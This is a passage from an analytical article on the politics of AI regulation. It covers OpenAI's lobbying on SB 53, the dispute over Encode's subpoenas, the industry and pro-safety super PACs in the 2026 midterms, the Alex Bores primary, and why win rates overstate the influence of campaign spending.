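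A company's public position can also be misleading. Revanur said that OpenAI had dropped its formal opposition to SB 53 but was still lobbying against it in Sacramento. The best evidence of a company's real position would be its private requests to legislators, compared with each draft of the bill. Without those, its actions after a law passes are useful evidence, such as whether it backs a stronger bill or asks Congress to override the law it endorsed.

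Groups that deal with companies also have to decide how hard to criticize them. After making OpenAI's subpoenas public, Encode issued a statement saying that OpenAI had reason to worry about collusion among its critics and wanted to be a force for good. Qureshi told Revanur that this looked like appeasement. Revanur replied that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state where it worked and wanted to keep cooperation possible. She believes that OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill partly vindicated her. A harms-focused group that sees the companies as the main problem may instead conclude that a subpoena led Encode to criticize OpenAI more politely.

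### The two campaign networks

The 2026 midterms raised the same problem on a larger scale, because AI money funded both sides. Most of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 to support light federal rules that override state laws. It had raised $125 million, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

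Public First, the network opposing Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million early in the year, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, and $40 million in all, according to Gage. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter.

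According to Gage, the industry's super PACs spent $27.9 million on particular candidates, and those favoring regulation spent $44.4 million. The second figure includes spending by a third set of groups, which Gage calls AI populists. They think the main problem is who controls AI, a view close to AI Now's. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, gets money from teachers' and professors' unions and from AI company employees, and wants to "make AI money politically toxic", which would include Anthropic's money.

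Harms-focused research and civil-rights groups mostly stayed out of election spending. Gage found none by the "AI ethics" faction, the category closest to them. That doesn't prove they refused Anthropic's help, since federal tax law bars charities from supporting candidates. There is no public report of any of these groups accepting it. But ARI's president, Brad Carson, also speaks for Public First. Consumer and child-safety groups that sign ARI's letters are therefore working with a leader of the Anthropic-funded campaign, whether or not they approve of its funding.

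### Alex Bores and the contested races

The most expensive contest between the networks was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, was Leading the Future's first target. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

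Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but Lasher was not a friendlier candidate. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that they brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has a stake in this account because Encode had campaigned for Bores's bill, but Weigel (2025) had noticed the same boost seven months earlier in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. The result is not encouraging for Public First either, since it outspent its opponent by nearly two to one and lost.

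Win rates in the November elections are a poor measure of influence because super PACs also spend on candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group whose strategy Leading the Future copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The table covers the general-election results that Gage names for the two AI networks, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats.

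| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida). Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) |

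Party alone predicts 12 of these 13 results. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so most of these candidates might have won or lost without any AI money. In Florida's 25th district, the only race where the networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. All ten candidates the populists opposed lost, but most were Republicans, so party could explain most of those losses too.

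The morning after the midterms, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for Transformer, that safety groups had "won big". That gives their spending too much credit, though Hashim also thought that AI hadn't decided most people's votes. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both can be true, since people can care about an issue and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway. The industry lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centers, which is stronger evidence of opposition to it. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win.

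The results may still change how Congress behaves. Hashim expects members to fear Leading the Future less and companies to soften their opposition to regulation. Wiener will be in the House. Public First had also tried to build support among Republicans, whose votes helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that the new majority will divide over AI because it includes so many different kinds of Democrat. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it will be back in 2028.
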